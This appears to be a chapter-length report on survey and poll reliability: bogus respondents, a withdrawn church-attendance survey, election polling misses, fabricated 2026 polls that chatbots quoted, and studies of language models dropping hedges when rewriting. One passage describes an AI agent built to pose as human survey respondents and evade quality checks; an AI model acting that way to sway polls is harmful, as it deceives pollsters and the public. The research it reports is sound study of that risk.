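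The random sample deserves more trust here, but not complete trust. British Social Attitudes moved away from face-to-face interviews because of the pandemic, and that may explain some of its 3-point fall. The two surveys also disagreed by 4 points in 2018, in the other direction, which fraud in 2024 can't explain. The evidence against a revival is therefore stronger than the evidence for a fall of exactly 3 points. The Church of England's own attendance data also count against a revival, because attendance has partly recovered since the pandemic but is still below its earlier level.

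Newer figures also show no rise in churchgoing among young adults. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports that 4% of adults under 35 interviewed in autumn 2025 attended a Christian service weekly, within the range of 3% to 5% recorded since 2017. Among people aged 70 and over, weekly attendance had halved since 2017, from 18% to 9%. A congregation can therefore look younger without gaining any young people, which may be why some churches' own impressions matched the withdrawn survey's findings.

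The reason a larger sample doesn't help is easy to see in a formula. Suppose a fraction b of the respondents are bogus, a share y of them claim to go to church, and the true share of churchgoers is t. The error they add is

bias = b × (y − t)

and the number of interviews isn't in it. If the true share were 9% and every bogus respondent claimed to be a monthly churchgoer, 3.3% of the sample, or about 430 people, would be enough to produce 12%. If only half of them made the claim, it would take about 960. Doubling the survey would simply bring in twice as many of them. The formula also shows why rare behaviour is so exposed: when t is close to zero, careless or dishonest answers can hardly do anything except push the estimate up.

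Statisticians combine the two kinds of error as

mean square error = variance + bias²

and *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) proposes a "total margin of error" based on its square root. With a true share of 9% and a bias of 3 points, the typical total error is 3.1 points for 1,000 interviews and 3.0 points for 13,146. An unbiased random sample of about 90 people would do as well.

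### Bogus and synthetic respondents

In a study for Pew, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three methods pollsters use to remove bogus respondents. He surveyed 11,114 American adults from an opt-in marketplace in November 2024, let everyone finish, and then worked out whom each method would have removed.

- *Trap questions* asked about things that almost nobody has done. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% claimed to have received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of four such questions.
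- *Prescreening* is a commercial service that checks people's devices and asks them a few questions before the survey starts. Nearly half of the respondents failed.
- *Voter-file matching* asks people for their name and address and looks for them in a national database of registered voters. It kept only 36%.

Nobody can know which respondents were bogus, so Mercer compared three signs of bogus answers. The first was answering "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes/no questions, and the second was giving a nonsensical answer to an open-ended question. The third was the order effect, the number of points an answer gains from appearing first in the list, which should be near zero if people are reading the questions.

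| Screening method | Respondents kept | "Yes" to 10 or more of 15 | Problematic written answers | Average order effect | Reported 2024 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,114 | 7% | 12% | 7 points | Tied |
| Trap questions | 9,151 | 1% | 7% | 3 points | Harris +3 |
| Prescreening | 5,745 | 2% | 5% | 4 points | Harris +6 |
| Voter-file matching | 3,977 | 12% | About 12% | 9 points | Harris +7 |

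Voter-file matching, seemingly the strictest of the three checks, made two of the symptoms worse. About half of the sample declined to give a name and address, and the method excluded them all. Most were genuine people who valued their privacy. Only 3% of them had answered "yes" ten or more times, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Some bogus respondents supplied details good enough to match a real voter, possibly somebody else's. Because the check mostly removed genuine respondents, bogus ones became a larger share of the remaining sample.

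In the last column, the unscreened sample's tie came closest to the election result, which Donald Trump won by between one and two points. Mercer's explanation is that Harris voters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, while bogus respondents mostly claimed to have voted for Trump. (In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, they mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, so they may just be naming the winner.) The two errors nearly cancelled. A poll can therefore be right about an election and still be unreliable on a question where nothing cancels the bogus answers.

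Bogus respondents also tend to claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers seek out those groups and claiming to belong to one gets a respondent into more surveys. In a 2023 Pew study, the average error of opt-in samples was nearly twice as large for these groups as for all adults. The most striking number in the Bible Society's report, the fourfold rise among 18- to 24-year-olds, was for one of these groups.

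Only 1% of the written answers in Mercer's survey looked AI-generated, although he warns that subtler ones may have escaped notice. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent to test how well such answers could avoid detection. It took surveys as an invented person, with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes, and passed standard quality checks 99.8% of the time. Westwood found that adding between 10 and 52 such respondents to a poll from the last week before the 2024 election could have reversed which candidate was ahead, and adding 55 to 97 could have moved the result outside the margin of error, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*.

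The smaller numbers reflect how close the election was more than anything about AI. In a poll of 1,000 people with a one-point lead, the leader has ten more supporters than the opponent, so eleven extra answers for the opponent reverse the order, whoever gives them. Westwood showed what synthetic respondents could do to a poll but didn't count them in real polls. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he and others overstate the case and conflate distinct risks, though they agree that AI poses potential challenges for surveys. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and one of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies online respondents. The errors in the church survey didn't require advanced AI. Westwood's more worrying point is that most subjects get far fewer polls than a presidential race, so a single bad poll can shape the coverage, as the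 church survey did.

### How far election polls miss

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared the 4,221 late-campaign polls behind Gigafact's fact-check with the results of the 608 American state-level races they covered, from 1998 to 2014. The typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) was 3.5 points on one candidate's share of the two-party vote. That is about twice the typical error of 1.8 points or so implied by a stated margin of ±3.5. Ranges that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls.

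Part of the gap exists because many pollsters leave the design effect out of their margins. The rest is harder to fix. Polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average, probably because pollsters have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and make similar guesses about who will vote. Averaging many polls reduces the random error but not this shared error.

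In a discussion under the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026), a reader objected that bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, and Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the study, agreed that doubling published margins shouldn't be a general rule. In the church survey, doubling the margin from ±0.7 to ±1.4 would still leave a 4-point rise looking overwhelming.

More recent records come in different units, and the numbers are deceptively alike.

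| Polls | Error | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| State races, 1998–2014 | 3.5 points | Typical miss of one poll on one candidate's share |
| All major races, 2024 | 3.3 points | Average miss of one poll on the lead |
| Midterms, 2026 | 3.5 points | Average amount by which Democrats beat the polling averages, on the lead |

An assistant that compared these three figures directly would wrongly report that polling accuracy hasn't changed. An error on a lead is about twice the error on one share, and an average miss is about four-fifths of the root mean square error if errors follow a bell curve. The 3.5 points in the first row therefore correspond to an average miss of about 5.6 points on the lead, compared with 3.3 in 2024.

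AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) examined 611 polls from the final two weeks and found an average miss of 3.3 points, down from 5.2 in 2016 and 5.3 in 2020. In the seven competitive states, more than nine in ten presidential polls came within their margin of error, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How did 2024 election polls fare?* (2024). Sampling alone would make a poll of 800 people miss the lead by about 2.8 points on average, so a 3.3-point miss leaves little room for other errors. But sampling errors go in both directions, and these mostly favored the Democrats. On average the polls overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points, and 2024 was the third presidential election in a row in which they had leaned that way.

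In November 2026 the polls erred in the other direction. Democrats beat the polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of about 2.8 in either direction since 1998, according to Morris in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026). The final polls for the national House vote had Democrats about 9 points ahead, and they were on track to win by about 14. Writing for Pew in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, Keeter (2026) rightly notes that the polls had the direction of the election right. But the final averages had the wrong candidate ahead in some individual races, including those for governor of Texas and senator in South Carolina, according to Stevenson in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

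Morris blames the models that pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result, so the samples seem to have contained the right people. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, suggests that pollsters may have overcorrected. After underrating Trump in three elections, many had adjusted their samples to match how people voted last time. Either way, an assistant that had learned from 2016, 2020 and 2024 to add a few points to the Republican would have made the 2026 forecasts worse.

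In the Texas Senate race, three polls all underestimated the Democrat's margin, and the one with the largest sample had the largest error. James Talarico won by 12.1 points. According to Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, the New York Times/Siena poll of 1,215 likely voters underestimated his margin by 5 points, AtlasIntel's poll of 1,678 by 6.2, and YouGov's poll of 2,141 by 8.1.

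Stevenson lists each poll's miss on the lead next to its published margin, which invites the mistake of comparing them directly. Of 21 final polls by those three firms and InsiderAdvantage in six close Senate races, 11 missed the lead by more than the published margin. That sounds terrible, but the margin for a two-candidate lead is about twice as large, and only four polls missed by more than that. Chance alone would produce about one. (Two of the four were InsiderAdvantage polls from mid to late October, so some voters may have changed their minds afterwards. A fifth firm, Emerson, had the largest average miss and isn't in this count.)

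### Reporting a figure that may be wrong

An assistant should name the type of sample in plain words. "An online survey of people who signed up to take surveys" is clearer to most readers than "opt-in panel". The type can be hard to find out, because the published methods of the religious surveys that Pew examined typically didn't make clear that the surveys had started with volunteers. If a pollster mentions an online panel but not random recruitment, "apparently volunteers" is a reasonable description.

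Labelling a poll "opt-in" shouldn't imply that it is wrong. Some opt-in pollsters have decent track records, as Dimock acknowledges in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (2026), though their methods are often too opaque for outsiders to know why. YouGov's average miss in the close Senate races was 4 points, the third best of the five firms. Volunteer samples are most likely to mislead about rare behaviour and young people, and the church survey covered both.

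An assistant also should not present the sampling margin as the total error. It can say "at least ±3.5 points" for a probability sample, but it is better to give no margin for a sample of volunteers, such as the church survey's. For a late election poll, it can instead report how far individual polls have missed the lead in the past, which was about 3 points on average in a good year and about 5 in bad ones.

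The assistant also has to check whether the finding has been withdrawn. Articles from 2025 that announce a revival are still online, and most probably don't mention the 2026 withdrawal. A model trained on them may repeat the 12% figure without searching, since the level of churchgoing looks like stable knowledge. Searching for the report's title together with "withdrawn" or "retracted" takes seconds. The assistant then has to read past the first relevant sentence on the page. Pew's article still says that the Bible Society "stands by its results", followed by a note in brackets about the retraction, so a filter that kept only the first sentence would report the opposite of the society's current position.

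Before 26 March 2026, checking for a retraction would have found nothing. Critics exposed the problem by comparing the survey with others, which they could do without seeing YouGov's fraud systems. Voas advised journalists to check with serious researchers when an advocacy group's survey sounds too good to be true. An assistant can similarly look for a random-sample survey on the same question, at least when a result is surprising and comes from a single source. Once Curtice published his paper in December 2025, an assistant could have reported that the two surveys disagreed.

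If a user asks today whether churchgoing is rising in Britain, an assistant could answer: "It probably isn't. A 2025 report said monthly attendance had risen to 12%, but its publisher withdrew it because of fraudulent survey responses. A long-running survey that picks people at random found that attendance fell from 12% to 9% between 2018 and 2024."

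## The fabricated Wedgewood polls in chatbot answers

YouGov's church survey mixed false respondents with genuine ones, but in 2026 two outfits that called themselves pollsters, Median Strategies and Wedgewood Polls, published American election polls that they had made up. The main aggregators kept Median's figures out, although several listed Wedgewood's, and chatbots quoted them for about three months. A margin of error is no help with a made-up poll. The important information is its provenance, the record of who produced a figure, for whom, when and how, and which intermediaries passed it on.

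### Two invented pollsters

Wedgewood first appeared in June 2026 with a poll of the Louisiana Senate primary. FiftyPlusOne, a poll aggregator set up by former staff of the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight, soon wrote to ask who was behind it. Wedgewood replied by email, naming its leaders and describing its start-up capital and plans, as Greenwood reports in *'It's Misinformation'* (2026). It also answered questions from The New York Times about its staff, funding, sampling and weighting. FiftyPlusOne, the Times, Decision Desk HQ and Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin all listed the polls.

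In *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) defend their vetting of Wedgewood. The firm gave them two names, and they independently confirmed that one of the two had worked in polling before. They also reviewed the methodology statement on the firm's website in detail. Nothing looked unusual, because pollsters do sometimes leave a company, start their own and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation.

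On 15 October Wedgewood sent FiftyPlusOne raw data that was also fraudulent, which led to Wedgewood's exposure. According to EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026), FiftyPlusOne reported, among other details, that all 511 respondent IDs in a Mississippi file had nine digits. That proves little by itself, since many systems issue IDs of a fixed length. On 20 October FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood to comment by midnight. Wedgewood instead posted a statement on X admitting that it had fabricated nearly everything, and soon deleted its account.

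Wedgewood said it was running an experiment to see how easily a fake pollster could gain attention. It maintained that one poll, which it had crowdfunded in Nebraska, was genuine. Talking Points Memo's *New Entrant Pollster Was Publishing All Fake Polls* suggests that Wedgewood may have made this claim because raising money for a fake poll could lead to a charge of wire fraud. An assistant should leave out the Nebraska poll too, because the only evidence for it comes from people who admit to inventing the rest.

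The polls had consequences, whether or not they were an experiment. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in a Michigan Democratic primary, said her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her in single digits. Reporters began calling to ask whether she would quit, and she eventually did.

Median Strategies was a cruder effort. In August 2026 it published at least three invented polls, on the Wisconsin and Nevada races for governor and the Los Angeles mayoral race. The campaign of Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass shared the one showing her about 12 points ahead. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne never listed any of them because the releases lacked basic information, such as who ran the firm, and Median didn't answer questions. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research,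 noticed that the Wisconsin methodology statement named neither the source of the voter file nor the company that had supposedly contacted part of the sample.

Radcliffe was cautious about this success. "There is a universe where they could have come up with plausible answers," she told the Associated Press. Wedgewood had given plausible answers two months earlier, and its polls were on her site.

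### 869 answers

The evidence on chatbots comes from Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit that was already monitoring them with the consultancy Dewey Square Group when the scandal broke. They asked seven platforms common voter questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, about 63 competitive races for the House, the Senate and governor. Between 24 July and 20 October they collected 151,872 answers. The nonprofit's *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026) reports a search of those answers for mentions of Wedgewood.

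The search found 869 answers that quoted a Wedgewood poll. They covered 15 of the 63 races and appeared on 83 of the 85 days of data collection. Copilot gave 298 of them, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147, Perplexity 79, ordinary Google search 41, Google's AI Mode 33 and Gemini 13.

Readers can't convert these counts into error rates because the group hasn't published how many answers each platform gave. The counts therefore don't show that Copilot was the worst platform or Gemini the best. If Copilot had given 40,000 answers and Gemini 2,000, both would have quoted Wedgewood in about 0.7% of them.

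Even those totals wouldn't be enough to compare the platforms, because many of the questions were about policies, candidates' backgrounds or voting rules, and nobody would expect a poll in the answer. A fairer denominator would be the number of answers that quoted any poll of the 15 affected races. Without it, we can't tell whether Gemini's 13 reflects good judgment about pollsters or just few answers that quoted polls.

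The same problem affects the overall rate, which is 0.6% (869 of 151,872 answers), or one answer in 175. If the answers were spread evenly over the races, about 36,000 of them would be about the 15 affected races, and the rate there would be 2.4%. The rate would be higher still among answers to questions about who was ahead.

The count is probably too low as well. The search could have missed answers that repeated Wedgewood's numbers without naming the firm, or that quoted an aggregator's average that included a Wedgewood poll. In a heavily polled race, one bad poll has little effect on the average. If one poll in ten is off by 5 points, a simple average moves by half a point. But Wedgewood's poll of the Mississippi Senate race appeared to be the only independent one, and the only one of any kind since August, according to Talking Points Memo, so there were almost no other polls to average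 it with.

Of 122 answers about the Georgia races, 34 presented the Wedgewood poll as the latest survey and 23 gave its sample size. None of the answers the group reviewed questioned the pollster, although the group doesn't specify how many it reviewed. Calling the poll "the latest" was a fair description of the table the assistant was using. A fake pollster therefore gains by publishing often, because an assistant that favours recent figures will keep choosing the newest row.

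Innovating for the Public Good notes that the answers continued without change through 20 October, the day of the admission. That is weaker evidence against the chatbots than it sounds, because the admission came that evening. Almost all of the 869 answers date from a time when newspapers and professional aggregators also believed the polls were real. A much better test would be how quickly each platform dropped the figures afterwards, but that can't be measured from these data. The group promised a final report covering more than 300,000 answers for early November, but it doesn't seem to have appeared as of early December 2026.

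### What the companies dispute

The companies' published replies all seem to address results other than the Wedgewood polls. Some of those results come from the same monitoring project and are reported in Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten.

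NPR reported these results in November, along with its own test, in which a reporter pressed five chatbots to suggest candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the replies.

| Company | Reply | Finding it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Part of the monitoring used an API (a connection for developers), so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active | Claude's error rate |
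| Anthropic | Claude's two lists of candidates answered the criteria in NPR's prompts | NPR's test |
| OpenAI | The experiment set out to elicit a particular response and isn't representative of how most voters use ChatGPT | NPR's test |
| Microsoft | It has improved Copilot's answers about elections | None |
| Meta | It has spent over $30 billion on safety and security in a decade | None |

SpaceX, which makes Grok, didn't reply. Only Anthropic's first objection might also apply to the Wedgewood count, because some of Claude's 147 answers may have come through the API. The nonprofit responded that an internal comparison had found Claude's API and web answers similar. It doesn't appear to have published that comparison, so the objection is unresolved. But it is hard to see which safeguard would have caught Wedgewood, since people who screen pollsters professionally had approved it.

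### How the figures got in

None of the roughly 1.45 million citations the group had collected were to Wedgewood's own website. The figures came through aggregators' tables.

| Website | Answers citing it | Share of the 869 |
|---|---|---|
| 270toWin | 481 | 55% |
| Pollsmax | 465 | 54% |
| RealClearPolling | 261 | 30% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 144 | 17% |
| PollingSource | 144 | 17% |
| Call The Map | 135 | 16% |
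| PoliAgg | 127 | 15% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 97 | 11% |
| None of these | 72 | 8% |

When an assistant quotes a Wedgewood poll and links to 270toWin, the citation is accurate, and a reader who clicks the link before 20 October finds the same figure in the table. But 270toWin did no polling, and its table presents a firm that nobody had heard of in May the same way as one that has polled elections for decades. Because 270toWin is an established election site, the reader can reasonably assume that somebody there has checked the number. The reader would have to search elsewhere to find out who Wedgewood was.

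Many of the answers also looked better supported than they were. The eight counts add up to 1,854, so the 797 answers that cited at least one of these sites cited 2.3 of them on average. When two aggregators list the same figure, this shows only that they copied it correctly, unless each had its own way of knowing that the interviews took place.

Vetting by several aggregators also adds less evidence than one might expect. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that nine in ten honest new firms and two in ten dishonest ones can satisfy an aggregator's questions. Passing then multiplies the odds that a firm is honest by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If a second aggregator's check were independent, passing both would multiply the odds by 4.5², or about 20. But a dishonest firm can give both aggregators the same convincing cover story. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne each did their own vetting,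 but both relied on answers from the same liars, so the combined factor stays close to 4.5. Sites that list a poll because another site listed it add no further evidence.

An assistant counting sources should therefore count pollsters. The same Wedgewood poll on four aggregators is one source. Polls by four different firms are four sources even if they all appear on one aggregator, provided the firms are real.

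Reporting a poll's sample size is normally good practice, but the sample size is itself a claim by the pollster. Wedgewood's Mississippi file has 511 rows, for which the usual formula gives a margin of error of ±4.3 points, even though Wedgewood interviewed no one. A chatbot that writes "a survey of 511 voters" tells readers that 511 people answered questions, and they may well trust the result more because of it. It could instead write "Wedgewood, which says it surveyed 511 voters", which is only two words longer and attributes the claim to the pollster.

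In the notes to a podcast with Radcliffe, Morris (2026) reports her view that social media accounts that collect polls should publish only verified results and link to the source instead of posting a screenshot. This advice would suit assistants too. An assistant that linked to the pollster's own release next to the aggregator's table would at least have to open the pollster's website. That check isn't enough on its own, because Wedgewood's website had a methodology statement.

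### What citation audits would have caught

Researchers who audit AI assistants' sources mostly check whether a source supports the claim or what kind of website it is. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest such audit at the time. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others.

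States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) mentions a more recent test that The New York Times commissioned. In that test, between 37% and 56% of Google AI Overviews, depending on the model, made claims that their cited sources didn't support. A typical Wedgewood answer would have passed this test, because the cited table did contain the figure.

For its own audit, States United collected 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google to voters' questions in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania early in 2026, and sorted the 3,481 links in them by type of website. State and local governments accounted for 41.5% of the links, nonprofits that States United considers trustworthy for 23.6%, Wikipedia for 12.3%, and a group of mixed and unreliable sites such as Reddit and YouTube for 7.6%. Sorting by type is a sensible test for answers about registration deadlines, because the office that sets a deadline also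 publishes it. Election polls have no such official source, and any sorting by type of website would presumably rate a well-known aggregator as reliable.

The two American projects also show how much an error rate depends on the questions. States United found no factual errors in its 2026 round, down from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google in autumn 2025. A few months later, Gardner found ChatGPT wrong or outdated on one voting question in ten. The rate was probably higher because the later study covered many more races, late in the campaign, and also counted outdated answers, though ChatGPT may have got worse. The sources chatbots cite also vary with the question. When the monitors repeated opponents' attacks on a candidate, the share of citations to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, and the share to local news rose to 31%.

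To catch the fabricated Wedgewood polls, an audit would have had to trace each figure to the organisation that produced it and check whether that organisation exists and does what it claims. This takes far longer than checking a link, but it may be feasible for a sample of a few hundred answers.

### What an assistant could have known before 20 October

An assistant can run several searches in the time it takes to write an answer, though it can't phone a pollster. The table shows what identity checks would have found.

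| Check | Median Strategies | Wedgewood Polls |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance | August 2026 | June 2026 |
| Named staff | None, and no reply to questions | Two names, supplied when FiftyPlusOne asked |
| Published methods | Incomplete | A full enough statement to satisfy FiftyPlusOne |
| Membership of a disclosure scheme | No sign of any | No sign of any |

Median fails every check in the table, so an assistant that ran the checks should have refused to use its polls. Wedgewood is harder to judge because it fails only the first and last, and neither failure is a strong reason for suspicion. Every honest pollster was new once, and many never join a disclosure scheme. Checking for named staff might have helped, since FiftyPlusOne had to ask who ran the firm, which suggests that the website didn't make it clear. The reassuring email went to the aggregators and not to the public, so an assistant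 had less information than FiftyPlusOne but might have reached a better conclusion.

Published methods are the weakest of the four checks, and they are getting weaker because, as Morris points out, AI tools now make it very easy to fabricate a pollster's paperwork, including the detailed tables of results by group. A complete methods statement therefore proves very little, though a missing one is still a bad sign, as it was for Median.

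Membership of a scheme such as AAPOR's Transparency Initiative is harder to fake, because the association lists the members. Checking that list would have distinguished both firms from many established ones. But, as with the British Polling Council, members promise to disclose their methods, which doesn't guarantee that their polls are good.

None of these checks would reliably have caught the Public Sentiment Institute, a third firm that got into trouble that summer. It did interview people about Florida's Republican primary for governor. FiftyPlusOne, which began looking at the payments only after a tip, found in public spending records that the campaign of one candidate, James Fishback, had paid the firm $1,575 on 9 June. The next day, the firm released a poll of the race without naming a sponsor. The firm then admitted that it had counted some respondents who chose another candidate,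 Jay Collins, as Fishback supporters because it didn't believe its own results. In the primary, Fishback got 10% and Collins finished in the mid-20s, about where the unaltered data had put him.

This supports the objection that vetting pollsters is the aggregators' job. Aggregators have staff who know the industry, can ask for raw data and can wait a week for an answer. An assistant replying in seconds can't do that, and if it tried to judge every pollster itself, it would probably reject some good ones. *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* (Clement, 2026) says that careful aggregators listed Wedgewood because of a lie. It would be unreasonable to expect a chatbot to detect a lie that fooled The New York Times.

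The objection is right about who could have detected the fraud, but it is less convincing as a reason for assistants to do nothing. Delegation works only if the assistant chooses aggregators that vet polls, and the two it cited most for Wedgewood's figures were 270toWin and Pollsmax, not The New York Times. FiftyPlusOne publishes its standards, so an assistant can learn what a listing there means, but the site also says it is "not the polls police" and can't guarantee that everybody acts in good faith. The pollster Roth Smith (2026), in *How Wedgewood’s sham polls fooled the media*, complains that the big news outlets have given up judging which polls are any good. If assistants also leave that judgment to others, everybody will depend on a few people at a few websites to make it.

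In 2010, Daily Kos, a left-leaning blog, concluded that its pollster, Research 2000, had supplied fraudulent polls. Gallup then placed the ultimate responsibility for poll data on whoever commissions or releases it, and compared them to a newspaper or broadcaster. Strictly speaking, an assistant doesn't commission or release polls, but it chooses which ones to show to people who will mostly never see the table, which is closer to an editor's job than a search engine's.

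Before 20 October, an assistant could reasonably have done no more than describe the firm and lower its confidence in the firm's polls. For a race with no other recent poll, it might have written: "The latest poll I found is by Wedgewood Polls, a firm that began publishing in June and has no record in earlier elections, so I wouldn't give it much weight." This wouldn't be an accusation, and it would be just as fair to an honest new firm. For a race with ten polls by established firms, the assistant could have left Wedgewood out.

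After 20 October the standard is much higher, because a search for the firm's name immediately turns up the admission. But the aggregators' clean-up may make the problem harder to spot. Decision Desk HQ removed 17 Wedgewood polls, so a reader who follows an old citation there won't find the figure and may not find an explanation. FiftyPlusOne kept the old polls of another suspect firm, Patriot Polling, and marked them as partisan. A row marked "withdrawn: fabricated" would be more useful to assistants than a missing one, because an assistant could use it to correct a figure it had already picked up from a site that was slower to delete it.

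## Rewriting experiments: how language models drop a source's caveats

The Wedgewood polls were false before any chatbot quoted them, but even a sound source that states its own uncertainty can mislead people if a model drops that uncertainty when restating it. Researchers have tested this mostly on scientific findings and medical notes. They have mostly studied hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "may", "about" or "suggests". In tests of models released up to the spring of 2026, rewrites often changed the strength of a claim, usually slightly, and strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. When a user asks them to check a text, the newest GPT models tend to add caveats instead.

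### From "may" to "is"

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models single sentences to rewrite. The 397 science sentences each reported a research finding, and the models had to paraphrase them or rewrite them for The New York Times. The 800 medical sentences came from chest X-ray reports, and the models had to paraphrase them or simplify them for a patient. In one typical failure, Gemini changed "may be" to "is" in a sentence about the happiness of having a child being strongest the first time.

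The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge the rewrites. It was given the source and the rewrite, unlabeled, and rated which sounded more certain on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It rated each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted the pair as a tie if the two ratings favored different texts. The table shows the share of rewrites that the judge rated more or less certain than the source.

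| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the science sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the X-ray reports. Models raised certainty most often when the source was most tentative. Of the quarter of science sentences with the weakest claims, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% sound more certain.

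The table overstates how often a reader would be misled because it counts every difference the judge flagged, however slight. People agree only weakly on such differences. The 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs scored about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched their average rating better than a typical individual did, but it also flagged differences where there were none. In an early trial with 100 pairs written to be equally certain, a version of the judge labeled 13 unequal and rated the rewrite as more certain in nine of them.

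If only clear differences count, the rate for news rewriting falls to between 4% and 16%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. These rates are far below 75%, but the worst model still clearly distorted about one in six rewrites, which is too many for a tool that people use to read about their health. The same judge also found a change in 24% of real news sentences that human journalists wrote about the same findings, but this comparison is rough because the journalists had more context than the models.

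A claim may also pass through several rewrites, for example from a paper to a press release to a news story to an assistant. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. For the science sentences, nearly all of the change came in the first round. For the X-ray reports, the changes kept accumulating, and the share of Claude Haiku's versions that were more certain than the source rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. One chain went from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to "may be present" to "are present", though each step looks like only a small error.

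The researchers also had the models paraphrase or summarise 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to what an assistant does. The judge rated 15% to 25% of the claims in this test as changed, with upward changes 3 to 11 times as common as downward ones. Nobody has yet checked this version of the judge against human readers.

### Hedges in clinical notes

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, followed individual findings through a rewrite. From 1,200 hospital documents, their software extracted 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and the phrase that sets its certainty, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". They sorted the phrases into five levels: firmly absent, probable, possible, unresolved, and merely something to check. Three models then wrote a handover summary for another clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. The main measures are

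- *findings retained*, the share of all the source's findings that appear in the output at all,
- *same level*, the share of the retained findings that keep the source's level of uncertainty, and
- *turned certain*, the share of the retained findings that lose the phrase entirely, so that the output asserts them outright.

Each model did the rewriting once with a plain instruction and once with a guarded one, which told it to add nothing to the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. Each table cell gives the plain result first and the guarded result second.

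| Model and task | Findings retained | Same level | Turned certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% |
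| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% |

Multiplying the first two measures gives the share of all findings that were kept with their uncertainty intact. For Gemini's summaries, that share was about 23% (0.50 × 0.46) with the plain instruction and 39% with the guarded one. A summary has to leave things out, so a low share isn't a failure in itself. But the versions written for patients, who are the least able to check a diagnosis, had the most false certainty.

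The "turned certain" column only approximates the share of hedges that the models dropped, because about a third of the 9,184 pairs are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", which contain no doubt to lose. Changing "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia" would reverse the finding, and the published rates don't separate such reversals from lost hedges. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds also found only about 82% of a sample of the extracted pairs correct. The gain from the guarded instruction is more reliable than the exact rates because both conditions used the same pairs.

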